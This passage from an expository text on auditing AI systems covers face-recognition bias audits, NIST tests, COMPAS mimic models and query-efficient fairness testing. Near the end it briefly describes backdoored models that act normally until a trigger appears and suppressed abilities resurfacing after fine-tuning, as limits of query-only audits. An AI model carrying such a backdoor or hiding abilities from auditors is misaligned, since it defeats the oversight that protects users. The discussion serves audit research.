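| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |

Error rates on darker women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies, and overall error rates also fell. Amazon's service had an overall error rate of 8.66 percent but misclassified 31.37 percent of darker women.

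Public naming may have caused the improvements, since the timing fits and IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates. But nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may also have improved without being named. The repeat also used the same 1,270 portraits. The companies hadn't received the set, but the original paper described it well enough for them to rebuild it, and a model tuned to official portraits might do less well on other photographs.

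IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46 percent on darker women, compared with the 16.97 percent that Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99 percent. Both figures may be correct, but a customer who uses every answer will see an error rate closer to 16.97 percent.

IBM responded to the audit partly by assembling a more diverse collection of faces to improve its products, taking the pictures from the photo site Flickr without the consent of the people in them. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warn that well-meant audits of face software can harm the groups they are supposed to protect.

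### Amazon's objections

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rejected the audit's findings in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Its main objection was that the audit tested facial analysis rather than facial recognition. Facial analysis guesses attributes such as sex, while facial recognition matches a face with other pictures of the same person. Amazon built the two features with different technology and data.

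Buolamwini replied that both facial analysis and facial recognition can do harm. *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), submitted to Congress, described recognition as one of several facial analysis tasks and cited a report that IBM had given New York police tools to search video for people by skin tone. Other researchers argued in an open letter that bias in one service is a legitimate reason to worry about the other, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*. Amazon was right that an error rate for guessing sex can't be converted into a rate of false identifications, but it can still be a good measure of how well the software guesses sex, which Amazon also sold as a feature.

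The company also said that results depend on the confidence threshold, and that police should accept only matches with at least 99 percent confidence. But Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* quotes a spokesperson for the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used the service, as saying, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office later added that it used the matches only as leads and that officers made the decisions.

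Amazon also objected that the audit had tested an old version of the software, which it had improved in November 2018, three months after the test. Amazon had then run its own test on more than 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. Buolamwini asked how many customers had moved to the new version, and pointed out that outsiders couldn't judge Amazon's test without knowing more about the images. Both results could be true, since the new version may have fixed the problem, or a comparison by ethnic group may have averaged over people with very different skin types.

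Amazon also compared portraits from parliamentary websites with a million other faces and found no false matches at the 99 percent threshold. It did not report how many correct matches this threshold would miss.

### Official measurements of face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software without examining how it works. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs that the developers can't see. The software computes a similarity score for two photographs and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false match occurs when the software matches photographs of two different people, and a false non-match occurs when it fails to match two photographs of the same person.

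In 2019, NIST reported that most of the face recognition algorithms it tested performed differently across demographic groups. False match rates for Asian and African American faces were often 10 to 100 times those for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

NIST has continued these tests. For *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, it set each algorithm's threshold to produce 3 false matches in 100,000 comparisons overall. It then measured the false match rate separately by region of birth, age and sex, always comparing two people from the same group.

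A talk by NIST scientist Grother (2026) in *Face Recognition* gives more recent figures for one algorithm, covering men aged 20 to 35 with a single threshold for everyone.

| Both men born in | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

The rate for two Ghanaian men was about 15 times the rate for two Polish men. For a Polish man paired with a Ghanaian man, it was at most about 1 in a million, so a test that paired people at random would have made the algorithm look far safer than it is for two Ghanaians.

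The difference matters more when police or a shop search a whole database. Suppose they compare a man's photograph with those of 10,000 other men from his country. If the program makes each comparison separately, at the rates above, it will produce an average of 0.4 false matches for a Polish man and 6.5 for a Ghanaian man. NIST cautions that some search programs work differently and need their own tests. An operator would also normally choose a stricter threshold for a search.

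NIST attributes the two types of error to different causes. False non-matches depend heavily on the photograph, and poor lighting of dark skin or a camera at the wrong height can raise them for one group. False matches differ between groups even in excellent photographs, which can happen when the training data contained too few people from a group. Better cameras would therefore reduce false non-matches but leave most of the difference in false matches. NIST doesn't inspect the training data, so its tests alone can't confirm the cause for a particular algorithm.

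NIST also tests classifiers that estimate age, which shops and websites use to keep out minors. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and demographic gaps were shrinking among the newest entries in NIST's May 2026 results. Customers who keep an older version won't benefit from these improvements, so a good result for the newest entry is weak evidence of how well the version they have installed works.

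### Errors after deployment

The number of people a face recognition system harms depends on its cameras, its match threshold and what staff do with a match, as well as on its error rates in the laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests involving a false match in the United States as of March 2026. Police held one of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Officers could have caught the software's error by watching the surveillance footage, which showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant.

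The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and staff confronted customers because of false matches, in one case searching an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years, noting that false positive rates were higher in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. These rates are direct evidence about the system in use, which neither Gender Shades nor NIST could supply. They don't show how much of the difference came from the algorithm, since stores can also differ in cameras, lighting and watchlist size.

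The nine arrests are a minimum count and can't be turned into an error rate. That would require the number of searches and the total number of false matches, including those that never came to light, which nobody knows.

### A hip-fracture detector that outperformed radiologists

An audit before deployment can look for failures while a hospital still has time to act on them. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system for the detection of proximal femoral fractures*, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2022) examined a model that detects hip fractures in emergency department X-rays. They had the model, the images and specialists to review the images, which was much better access than Amazon's critics had.

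The model's AUC was 0.994 on 200 X-rays with fractures and 200 without, from the Adelaide hospital that had supplied the training data. Five radiologists reached 0.969. On images from Stanford in California, the model's AUC was 0.980, with a confidence interval of 0.931 to 1.000. These results were excellent by the usual standards, and the model's performance held up better at the second hospital than that of the pneumonia models trained on several hospitals' X-rays.

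The audit nevertheless found two obstacles to safe use. One was that errors were more common in patients with abnormal bones, such as those with Paget's disease, which distorts bone growth. These patients are too rare to affect the AUC much, so a reviewer has to look at individual cases or group them by diagnosis to notice the problem.

The other obstacle was the threshold for reporting a fracture, which no longer suited the images from Stanford. AUC can't reveal this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose fractures score around 0.8 at one hospital and healthy hips around 0.3, and the model reports a fracture above 0.5. If every score is half as high at another hospital, the order and the AUC stay the same, but the model misses nearly all the fractures.

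A hospital that wanted to use the detector would therefore need to check the threshold on its own X-rays first, and have a radiologist take particular care with patients whose bones are abnormal. The study was preclinical, so it doesn't show how many fractures doctors would miss with the model's help.

### Auditing from recorded scores

Outsiders sometimes can't submit any inputs. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained data from a Florida county through a public records request and reported that the tool wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant much the same risk in both groups.

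*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses this dispute to show that two analyses of the same data can reach opposite conclusions if they apply different standards of fairness.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Rated high-risk | 50 | 30 |
| Rated high-risk and reoffend | 30 | 18 |
| Share of high-risk ratings that prove correct | 60% | 60% |
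| Share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 40% | 17% |

A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, but someone in group A who won't reoffend is more than twice as likely to get one as someone in the other group who won't. An auditor couldn't determine which of these two measures matters by running more queries.

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, developed a way to learn more from such records. It requires the risk scores the tool gave to real people, some facts about those people, and what happened to them later. The procedure is as follows:

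1. If the scores don't rise evenly with the observed risk, rescale them until they do.
2. Train a simple model, the mimic, to predict the tool's score S from the facts x, by minimising the average of (S(x) − Ŝ(x))², where Ŝ is the mimic's prediction.
3. Train a second model of the same type, on the same people and facts, to predict the real outcome.
4. Compare how much each fact adds to the predicted risk in the two models.

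The last step needs models whose parts an auditor can read separately. Tan and colleagues used a type that adds up one contribution for each fact and, optionally, one for each pair of facts:

g(y) = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here y is the prediction, and g puts it on a scale where contributions add up. Each hᵢ is a curve showing how much one feature, such as age, contributes at each value. Where the mimic's curve lies above the outcome model's, the tool assigns more risk than the outcomes justify.

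The method was first tested on tools whose workings were partly known. A model trained to mimic the scores of a simple published formula for finding weapons in police stops recovered the correct weights of 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other input a weight of zero. A model trained to mimic a Chicago police score gave no importance to the eight inputs, including race and sex, that the police said they hadn't used.

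For COMPAS, the mimic and the outcome model largely agreed about the effect of previous offences. They disagreed about race, because COMPAS assigned more risk to African Americans and less to white defendants than the recorded outcomes supported. COMPAS also assigned too much risk to women, and low risk to defendants aged 18 and 19, although they appeared most likely to reoffend.

These differences don't reveal how COMPAS produces its scores. Tan and colleagues included race in the mimic so that it would pick up racial differences even if COMPAS used only proxies. The recorded outcomes may also reflect unequal policing. Some groups were small, with only 3 percent of the records coming from people aged 18 to 20.

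The mimic also imitated COMPAS poorly. Its typical error was about 2 points on a 10-point scale, and more complex models did no better. To find out whether the records lacked something important, Tan and colleagues checked whether the mimic and the outcome model made their largest errors on the same people. If COMPAS uses a relevant fact that the auditor lacks, both models will tend to make large errors on the people for whom that fact matters. The correlation between their errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three tools, which suggests the county's records omitted something COMPAS used. Adding 3,000 more people barely improved the mimic, so too little data was probably not the main problem.

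The method can also lead auditors to questions they had not considered. In records from the lender Lending Club, having a mortgage in 2007 and 2008 raised the actual risk of default much more than it raised the company's risk score. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company updated its model slowly during the housing crisis. The records are consistent with this, but only the company could confirm it.

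### Audits required by law

Legal requirements could give auditors records that outsiders lack. Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers must publish the results of yearly bias audits of their hiring tools. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to job applicants, which the law also requires.

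The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because each employer decides whether its software plays a large enough part in hiring for the law to apply. An outsider can't tell a company that has no such tool from one that has wrongly exempted itself. Nearly all the published audits reported selection rates above the four-fifths mark. Wright and colleagues point out that the employers' discretion could also explain this, since a company with a bad result has a reason to stop using the tool or to decide that the law doesn't cover it.

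Enforcement has done little to fill the gap. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

A yearly audit can also be out of date soon after publication. Microsoft's gap between groups fell from 20.8 points to 1.5 in little more than a year, and a later update could also make a product worse. Vadlamani and colleagues argue for continuous monitoring instead, because the people a system classifies and the ways its users rely on it also change after release. Such monitoring needs a steady supply of data on real decisions and outcomes, which the company running the system usually holds.

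## What a given number of queries can prove

What an audit can prove depends on how many test cases the auditor runs and how the auditor chooses them. The simplest way is to choose them at random.

### No errors in 300 random cases

Suppose an auditor draws 300 cases at random from those a classifier will receive in use, and the classifier gets all of them right. If its true error rate were p, the chance of this result would be

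(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If a classifier's error rate is 1 percent, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random cases is 4.9 percent, and the chance is smaller for any higher rate. An auditor who finds none can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. In general, if n random cases contain no errors, the auditor can say with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

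| Error rate to rule out | Random cases needed, with no errors | Random cases needed for a group that makes up 5% of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | About 6,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 60,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | About 600,000 |

The last column is 20 times larger because only one random case in 20 comes from the group. If the auditor can recognise the group's members in advance, they can screen 6,000 random cases and send only about 300 to the model.

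The 300 cases do provide a weaker guarantee for groups. If the classifier is wrong on at most 1 percent of all cases, a group that makes up 5 percent of cases can have an error rate of at most 20 percent, even if it contains every error. The auditor can therefore rule out any group of that size with accuracy below 80 percent, without searching for groups. But few classifiers are accurate enough to benefit. A classifier with a 5 percent error rate will almost certainly make a mistake in 300 random cases, and a single mistake raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

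These figures also hold only if the cases come from the right population. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that an audit of a language model can overestimate or underestimate a gap between groups if the queries don't represent the people the model serves. It proposes that auditors with access to different populations pool their results, with each querying the model on its own cases and sharing only summary statistics. This also spreads the cost.

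### Refuting and certifying

A developer might make a universal claim about a classifier, such as that changing an applicant's sex never changes the decision, or that no small perturbation causes an error. One counterexample refutes such a claim, but no number of passed tests proves it, because a model that fails only on an untested input gives the same answers during the audit as a model that never fails. For the same reason, measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

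An auditor can avoid this problem by testing random inputs, but this supports only the weaker claim that errors are rare. The auditor can also make an assumption about the model, for example that a lender's model approves everyone with an income above some cutoff and rejects everyone else. Under that assumption, one approval at an income of 30,000 proves that the model approves everyone who earns more. The proof fails if the model also uses postcodes.

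Claims about averages are harder to refute than universal claims. If a developer claims at least 80 percent accuracy in every large group, one error doesn't refute the claim, because it allows for some errors. The auditor needs to find enough errors in one group that bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

### Choosing queries to measure a gap

Assumptions about the model can also reduce the number of queries needed to measure unfairness. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, studied an auditor who wants to estimate the gap between two groups' acceptance rates,

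μ(h) = P(h(x) = 1 | group 1) − P(h(x) = 1 | group 0),

to within a tolerance ε. The auditor has plenty of data about the population and knows that the model h belongs to some class H, such as linear classifiers, but doesn't know which member of H it is.

With random sampling, the number of queries needed to estimate the gap between two groups' acceptance rates to within ε is proportional to 1/ε². If both rates are near 50 percent, an auditor needs about 4,800 queries per group to estimate the gap to within 2 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, and about 19,200 per group for 1 point.

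Yan and Zhang describe an alternative that chooses each query in light of the earlier answers:

1. Keep every model in H that agrees with the answers so far. These models form the version space.
2. Find the smallest and largest gap among them.
3. If the two differ by at most 2ε, stop and report the midpoint.
4. Otherwise, choose the query that leaves the least work to do in the worst case, and repeat.

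Suppose a lender approves everyone above a cutoff on a credit score from 1 to 100. Each well-chosen query halves the range of possible cutoffs, so seven are enough to find the cutoff. The auditor can then calculate the gap from population data without any more queries.

If the model belongs to H, the true gap is certain to be within ε of the reported one. The estimate also stays accurate if the company later switches to another model in H that gives the same answers to the audit's queries. Yan and Zhang call this property manipulation-proofness.

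This certainty can take many queries. In one of their examples, a group has n members and H contains a model for every possible pattern of decisions about them. Random sampling will probably estimate the gap to within 25 points after a few queries, however large n is. A manipulation-proof estimate requires the auditor to query about half the group, because the model could have accepted all the others or rejected them all.

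Finding the best query in step 4 is also computationally intractable in general. Yan and Zhang therefore offer a practical version in which a learning algorithm guesses the model. The program then submits a set of queries that would be enough to determine the gap if the guess were right. If all the answers match the guess, the audit is finished. If not, the algorithm uses the mismatch to make a new guess, and the process repeats.

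### When choosing queries doesn't help

The savings depend on how varied the models in H are. One measure of variety is the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs for which H contains a model for every possible pattern of answers. Yan and Zhang proved that, when d is at least 1,600 and ε is at most 0.025, an auditor may need a number of queries proportional to

min(d, 1/ε²).

With fewer queries, there is always some population and some model in H for which the estimate's error exceeds the tolerance more than one time in eight.

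For a tolerance of 2 percentage points, 1/ε² is 2,500. Large neural networks have VC dimensions far above that, so in the worst case no choice of queries can do much better than random sampling. With simple models, the auditor can use far fewer queries. For linear classifiers and groups whose features follow normal distributions, Yan and Zhang give a method that needs roughly one short search per feature.

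The lower bound describes the hardest case, so an auditor may do better on a neural network that behaves simply.

### Measuring several properties at once

Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2025), in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, don't assume that the auditor knows the model's class. In the simplest version of their method, every feature and every answer is either +1 or −1. Any classifier then equals a weighted sum

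h(x) = Σ ĥ(S) ψ_S(x),

where S ranges over all sets of features. If the features are independent and evenly split, ψ_S(x) is just the product of the features in S. The weights ĥ(S) are called Fourier coefficients, and their squares add up to 1.

With n features there are 2ⁿ coefficients, too many to measure one by one, so the auditor looks only for the large ones. The auditor starts with all the coefficients in one bucket, splits it in two, uses queries to estimate the total squared weight in each half, and discards any half below a threshold. The auditor then repeats this with the remaining buckets until each holds a single coefficient.

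The coefficients can be used to calculate how easily the classifier's answers change. If noise flips each feature with probability (1 − ρ)/2, the chance that the answer changes is

½ [1 − Σ ρ^|S| ĥ(S)²],

where |S| is the number of features in S. With ρ = 0.8, each feature flips 10 percent of the time. A classifier that simply repeats one feature then changes its answer 10 percent of the time, and one that multiplies three features does so 24.4 percent of the time. (The paper equates the chance of a change with the sum itself, but the sum measures agreement, so the conversion above is necessary.)

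Ajarra and colleagues show that their method needs a number of queries roughly proportional to 1/ε for this kind of robustness and for a similar measure of individual fairness. For the gap between groups, the number is roughly proportional to 1/ε², as with random sampling, and they prove a lower bound that grows at the same rate.

In Ajarra and colleagues' experiments, the method estimated the gap between groups more accurately than the random baseline for all nine combinations of dataset and model. The average error fell from 7.7 percentage points to 0.6 for the best combination, but only from 12.7 to 12.0 for another. The baseline looks weak, because its average error was 22.5 points for two combinations and 25.4 for a third, while a few hundred random cases from two equally large groups should give an average error of about 6 points or less. The paper describes the baseline as sampling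 from the space of input features, so it may have measured the gap for a population unlike the real one.

### Fewer queries to language models

*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) adapts the version-space idea to language models that return scores. It measures the gap between two groups in AUC, the measure of ranking quality. The auditor can't list every model that fits the answers, so the method trains two small language models instead. Both must roughly match the scores the audited model has returned so far, but one makes the gap as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible. The next queries are the texts on which these two models disagree most. As answers accumulate, the two gaps should move closer together.

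The table shows how many queries it took for the average error to fall below a tolerance. In the first audit, Hartmann and colleagues trained a hate-speech classifier to be biased, with a gap of about 0.14. In the second, GPT-4.1-mini guessed people's occupations from short biographies, and the gap between men and women was about 0.02 to 0.045. Stratified sampling draws at random within each group.

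| Audited model | Tolerance | Active selection | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hate-speech classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Biased hate-speech classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The number of queries fell by a factor of 41 in the first row but by a factor of only 5 for GPT-4.1-mini at the same tolerance. The last row means little, because an auditor who sent no queries and reported a gap of zero would also have been within 0.05 of the truth.

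A real auditor wouldn't know the true gap, so they couldn't tell when the error fell below the tolerance and would have to rely on the interval between the two small models' gaps. For the hate-speech classifier, this interval contained the true gap more than 95 percent of the time. It did so less often for GPT-4.1-mini, which the small models imitate less well. Hartmann and colleagues advise treating such intervals as a working guide, not a guarantee. The method saves queries, but it still requires a pool of texts with known labels and groups (about 50,000 in each audit).

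Hartmann and colleagues prefer to report an interval rather than a pass or a fail. A regulator could still base a decision on the interval, for instance by declaring a violation only if all of it lies above the legal limit.

### Many groups at once

With more than two groups, an auditor may want to find the largest gap in acceptance rates between any two of them. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes a query that contains one person from each group. The company returns only the differences between the model's decisions on these people. If the model accepts the people from groups A and C and rejects the person from group B, the answers are 1 for A minus B, 0 for A minus C, and −1 for B minus C. Averaged over many queries, these differences equal the gaps in acceptance rates, no matter how the auditor matches people across groups.

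The auditor keeps a list of possible patterns of differences and draws combinations of people at random, but submits a combination only if the patterns still on the list disagree about it. Ajarra and Basu give upper and lower bounds on the number of queries needed to learn the pattern. The bounds depend on the tolerance and on how varied the possible patterns are. One measure of variety is the size of the largest set of queries where, for each query, some possible pattern differs from a reference pattern on that query and no other in the set. If the set is large, the auditor may have to check its queries one by one.

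In the experiments, the method generally had smaller errors after 1,000 queries than either random sampling or reconstructing the model. Reconstruction could bring the error essentially to zero when the true model was on the auditor's finite list of candidates. On COMPAS, the new method had an error of 0.00002 and Yan and Zhang's algorithm had an error of 0.00005, a difference too small to matter in practice.

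Ajarra and Basu designed the queries partly to reveal less about the company's model. But with yes-or-no decisions, any nonzero difference reveals every decision in that query, so the decisions stay private only when the model makes the same one for everyone in the query. Each query also requires one decision per group, so 1,000 queries with four groups use 4,000 ordinary model runs.

### Testing while searching for failures

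Active estimation measures gaps between groups that the auditor has already chosen. An auditor searching for failures chooses groups along the way, often labels only 10 to 50 cases, and stops when the evidence seems strong enough. An ordinary significance test isn't valid for this kind of search, because an auditor who repeats the test after every case, with no limit on the number of cases, will eventually reject even a sound model.

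*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that lets the auditor change groups and stop at any time. The paper defines a failure mode as a group that makes up at least a share ε of the population and has an average score V(S) below a threshold q. The test measures evidence against two opposing hypotheses.

**The model's null** is that no failure mode exists:

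V(S) ≥ q for every group S with a share of at least ε.

**The auditor's null** is that this auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a budget of m cases and keep sampling from failing groups after that:

for some τ ≤ m, V(Sₜ) < q for every t ≥ τ,

where Sₜ is the group the auditor chooses for case t.

Rejecting the model's null means that the model has a failure mode, while rejecting the auditor's null means that the model has passed this audit. The two hypotheses can't both be true, but both are false when a failure mode exists that the auditor's strategy can't find.

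### Evidence as winnings

The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the model's null. For each case, they choose a group, draw a case from it at random and multiply their wealth by

(probability of the result if accuracy is r) / (probability of the result if accuracy is q),

where r is the lower accuracy that the auditor is betting on.

Suppose the threshold q is 0.8 and the auditor bets on r = 0.5. An error has probability 0.5 under the bet and 0.2 at the threshold, so it multiplies wealth by 2.5. A correct answer has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, so it multiplies wealth by 0.625. The auditor rejects the model's null when wealth reaches 20.

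| Case | Result | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Error | 2.5 | 2.50 |
| 2 | Error | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 3 | Correct | 0.625 | 3.91 |
| 4 | Error | 2.5 | 9.77 |
| 5 | Error | 2.5 | 24.41 |

Here the audit stops after five cases. Four errors in a row would also be enough, since 2.5⁴ is about 39, but three would not, since 2.5³ is about 15.6.

The stopping level of 20 limits false alarms to 5 percent. If a group's accuracy is exactly 80 percent, the average multiplier is

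0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1,

and if its accuracy is higher, the average is below 1. When the model's null is true, the auditor therefore can't expect to make money, whichever groups they choose and whatever they have seen so far. Under these conditions, a result called Ville's inequality limits the chance that wealth ever reaches 1/α to at most α. With α = 0.05, the stopping level is 20.

The guarantee depends on drawing each case at random from a sufficiently large group. An auditor who resubmitted four inputs that had already failed in an informal trial could reach a wealth of 39 against almost any model. Tests written by people or language models raise a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that failures on generated cases show that the model does badly on some group, but that this group may be rarer in actual use than the audit assumes.

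### Better bets

A bet on 50 percent accuracy is good for finding severe failures but poor for finding mild ones. At the multipliers above, each error offsets about two correct answers, so wealth tends to grow only if more than about 34 percent of answers are wrong. A group with 70 percent accuracy is a failure mode, but only 30 percent of its answers are wrong, so this bet will usually miss it. A bet on r = 0.7 would detect that group after roughly 100 cases. The bet on r = 0.5 needs only about 13 cases to detect a group with 50 percent accuracy.

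Zhou and colleagues therefore let the auditor adjust r after each case, using only earlier results. They also address the losses an auditor makes while still learning where the failures are. In the example, ten correct answers at the start would reduce wealth to 0.009, and the auditor would then need nine errors in a row to reach 20. Instead, the auditor can divide the initial stake among bets that start at different times. With equal stakes on each of the first 20 starting points, six errors in a row would be enough. However, an auditor who finds the failure mode immediately would also need six errors, instead of four.

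### What passing means

A similar bet tests the auditor's null, but here wealth grows when the model answers correctly. If the auditor bets on 90 percent accuracy against a threshold of 80 percent, a correct answer multiplies wealth by 1.125 and an error halves it. Wealth reaches 20 after 26 correct answers in a row, and each error raises the number of correct answers needed by about six.

This bet can begin only at case m, and Zhou and colleagues proved that no valid test can do better before then. Until case m, a strategy that is about to find a failure mode can produce the same results as one that never will. A test that passed sound models before case m more than 5 percent of the time would therefore also wrongly pass flawed ones more than 5 percent of the time. In the example, with m = 40, a model needs at least 65 cases to pass but can fail after four.

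The auditor can run both tests without a stricter threshold because at most one of the two hypotheses is true, so the overall chance of rejecting a true one stays at 5 percent. That figure doesn't include cases where a flawed model passes because the auditor's strategy was too weak to find the flaw, since the auditor's null hypothesis is false in those cases.

Passing an audit can certify that no failure mode exists only under a further assumption. Zhou and colleagues call a strategy asymptotically consistent if, whenever a failure mode exists, the groups it selects eventually have accuracy below the threshold. They proved that, with such a strategy, the model's null and the auditor's null become opposites as m grows without limit. A strategy can meet this condition by labelling random cases and fitting a model that predicts where errors occur, as long as its predictions become accurate with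 enough data. But real audits have limited budgets, and the theorem doesn't specify how large m must be.

Random testing can certify a nearly perfect model without this assumption. In the example, 300 random cases without an error are enough to rule out any group that makes up 5 percent of cases and has accuracy below 80 percent.

For other models, the definition of a failure mode can be too strict to be useful because it covers every possible group, including a small cluster of errors combined with enough correct answers to reach the minimum size. Zhou and colleagues treat correctness on each input as partly random, so a model that makes occasional mistakes evenly across all inputs can still satisfy the null hypothesis.

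### Simulated failures on science questions

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions in chemistry, biology and physics. They simulated the answers rather than auditing a real model, using a probability of a correct answer that they assigned to each combination of subject and educational level. The threshold was 85 percent, and a failure mode had to make up at least 5 percent of the questions.

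| Planted failure | Accuracy on chemistry |
|---|---|
| Large | 25–40% |
| Medium | 50–75% |
| Small | 60–77% |
| None | 92–96% |

The researchers ran each version 100 times, with a budget m of 40 and a limit of 250 cases. The adaptive auditor wasn't given the subjects or levels. It trained small neural networks on the question text and the results so far to predict where the model would fail.

Among the adaptive tests, the one that both adjusted r and divided the stake across starting points found the planted failures most often. An auditor who knew the failing group in advance needed only about 15 to 25 cases. Two less flexible strategies often passed the flawed models. One sampled evenly across known groups, and the other learned where to look from 30 preliminary cases and then stopped learning. When there was no planted failure, every method passed the model at a high rate, but the better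 auditors needed more cases to pass it because they kept finding harder questions.

These failures were fairly easy to find. Chemistry makes up 42 percent of the questions, far more than the 5 percent minimum. The large failure alone would have limited the model's overall accuracy to at most 75 percent, so ordinary random testing would also have revealed a problem. The sound model met the threshold in every combination of subject and level, so the simulation didn't test whether errors concentrated in groups smaller than the 5 percent minimum could cause false alarms.

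### An audit of clinical notes

The second experiment used a language model system that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing, drug use and family contacts, from hospital notes. Experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the experts 88 percent of the time overall, but agreement ranged by category from 58 percent, for identifying high-priority patients, to 100 percent. It was 68 percent for finding patients' contacts.

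Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at 83 percent, and 11 of the 28 categories fell below it. They ran each method 40 times, with up to 400 comparisons per run. Apart from an auditor who already knew which categories were weak, the test that had done best on the science questions again rejected the null hypothesis for the model most often and needed the fewest comparisons. The adaptive auditor increasingly chose comparisons from the weak categories. The rank correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84. The auditor had no list of categories, but its input included each comparison's category definition, so the categories were easy to tell apart.

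Each category accounts for only 3.6 percent of the comparisons, so none is large enough to count as a failure mode alone. The two worst categories together make up 7.1 percent and have 63 percent agreement, so they clearly count as one. For categories closer to the threshold, 81 notes are too few to be sure that agreement is below it. The system agreed with the experts on 79 percent of the mental health comparisons, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 70 to 88 percent, so the true rate could be above the threshold.

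## How access, query budgets and honest answers change what an audit finds

A guarantee based on a number of queries holds only if the company gives the auditor the same answers it gives its users. Researchers disagree about whether queries are enough or whether a serious audit requires looking inside the model. Some have begun to test this by giving auditors different resources and comparing what they find.

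### The case that queries are not enough

Casper and colleagues argue that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it from inputs and outputs alone. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and their guesses shape the result. A model with a backdoor, for example, behaves normally until an input contains a particular trigger, so an auditor who never tests the trigger will miss the backdoor.

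An auditor who has the model's weights can compute gradients directly instead of estimating them from queries. They can also alter the activations, which can expose failures that are hard to find by changing the input. They can train the model a little further to see whether a harmful ability that the developers suppressed comes back. Training data and documentation can help the auditor decide which biases to test for first, for example by showing that an unrepresentative group of people wrote the training examples.

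Casper and colleagues also think that white-box access can provide better evidence that a fault is absent. Their example is a language model that might pander to its users' politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations and check them for pandering. An auditor who can see the activations can try to train a classifier on them to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If no classifier can do it, the model has no basis for treating the two groups differently. But a different classifier may succeed where the auditor's failed, so this is another search in which finding nothing doesn't prove that nothing is there. A capable model will also probably represent a political view that the user has stated, in which case a classifier can succeed whether or not the model panders.

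### The case for queries as the minimum

Cen and Alur compare queries with other access a company might give an auditor, such as the training data or details of the training procedure. The same data or procedure can produce many models that differ in accuracy and fairness, so an auditor needs to query the finished model to see how it behaves. Queries also reveal few trade secrets. Because the same test still works after the developer changes the model's design, it is practical to repeat an audit or use it on a competitor's product.

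Cen and Alur accept that an auditor can't learn a developer's intentions from outputs, though intentions often matter under US law. Around 2017, one of Facebook's ranking formulas gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. This unintentionally promoted emotional posts, and the company didn't detect the problem until 2019. An auditor who had seen the formula could have asked the company sooner to justify it.

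In their view, how much access an auditor needs beyond queries depends on the hypothesis under test. New York City's hiring law is about selection rates, so an auditor with a suitable set of applicants probably needs only the tool's decisions. Checking that someone's data no longer influences a model may require knowing more about the model. The burden of proof matters too. If the law presumes that a tool complies, the auditor has to prove otherwise, so the company has little reason to disclose anything. Reversing the presumption makes the company supply the evidence.

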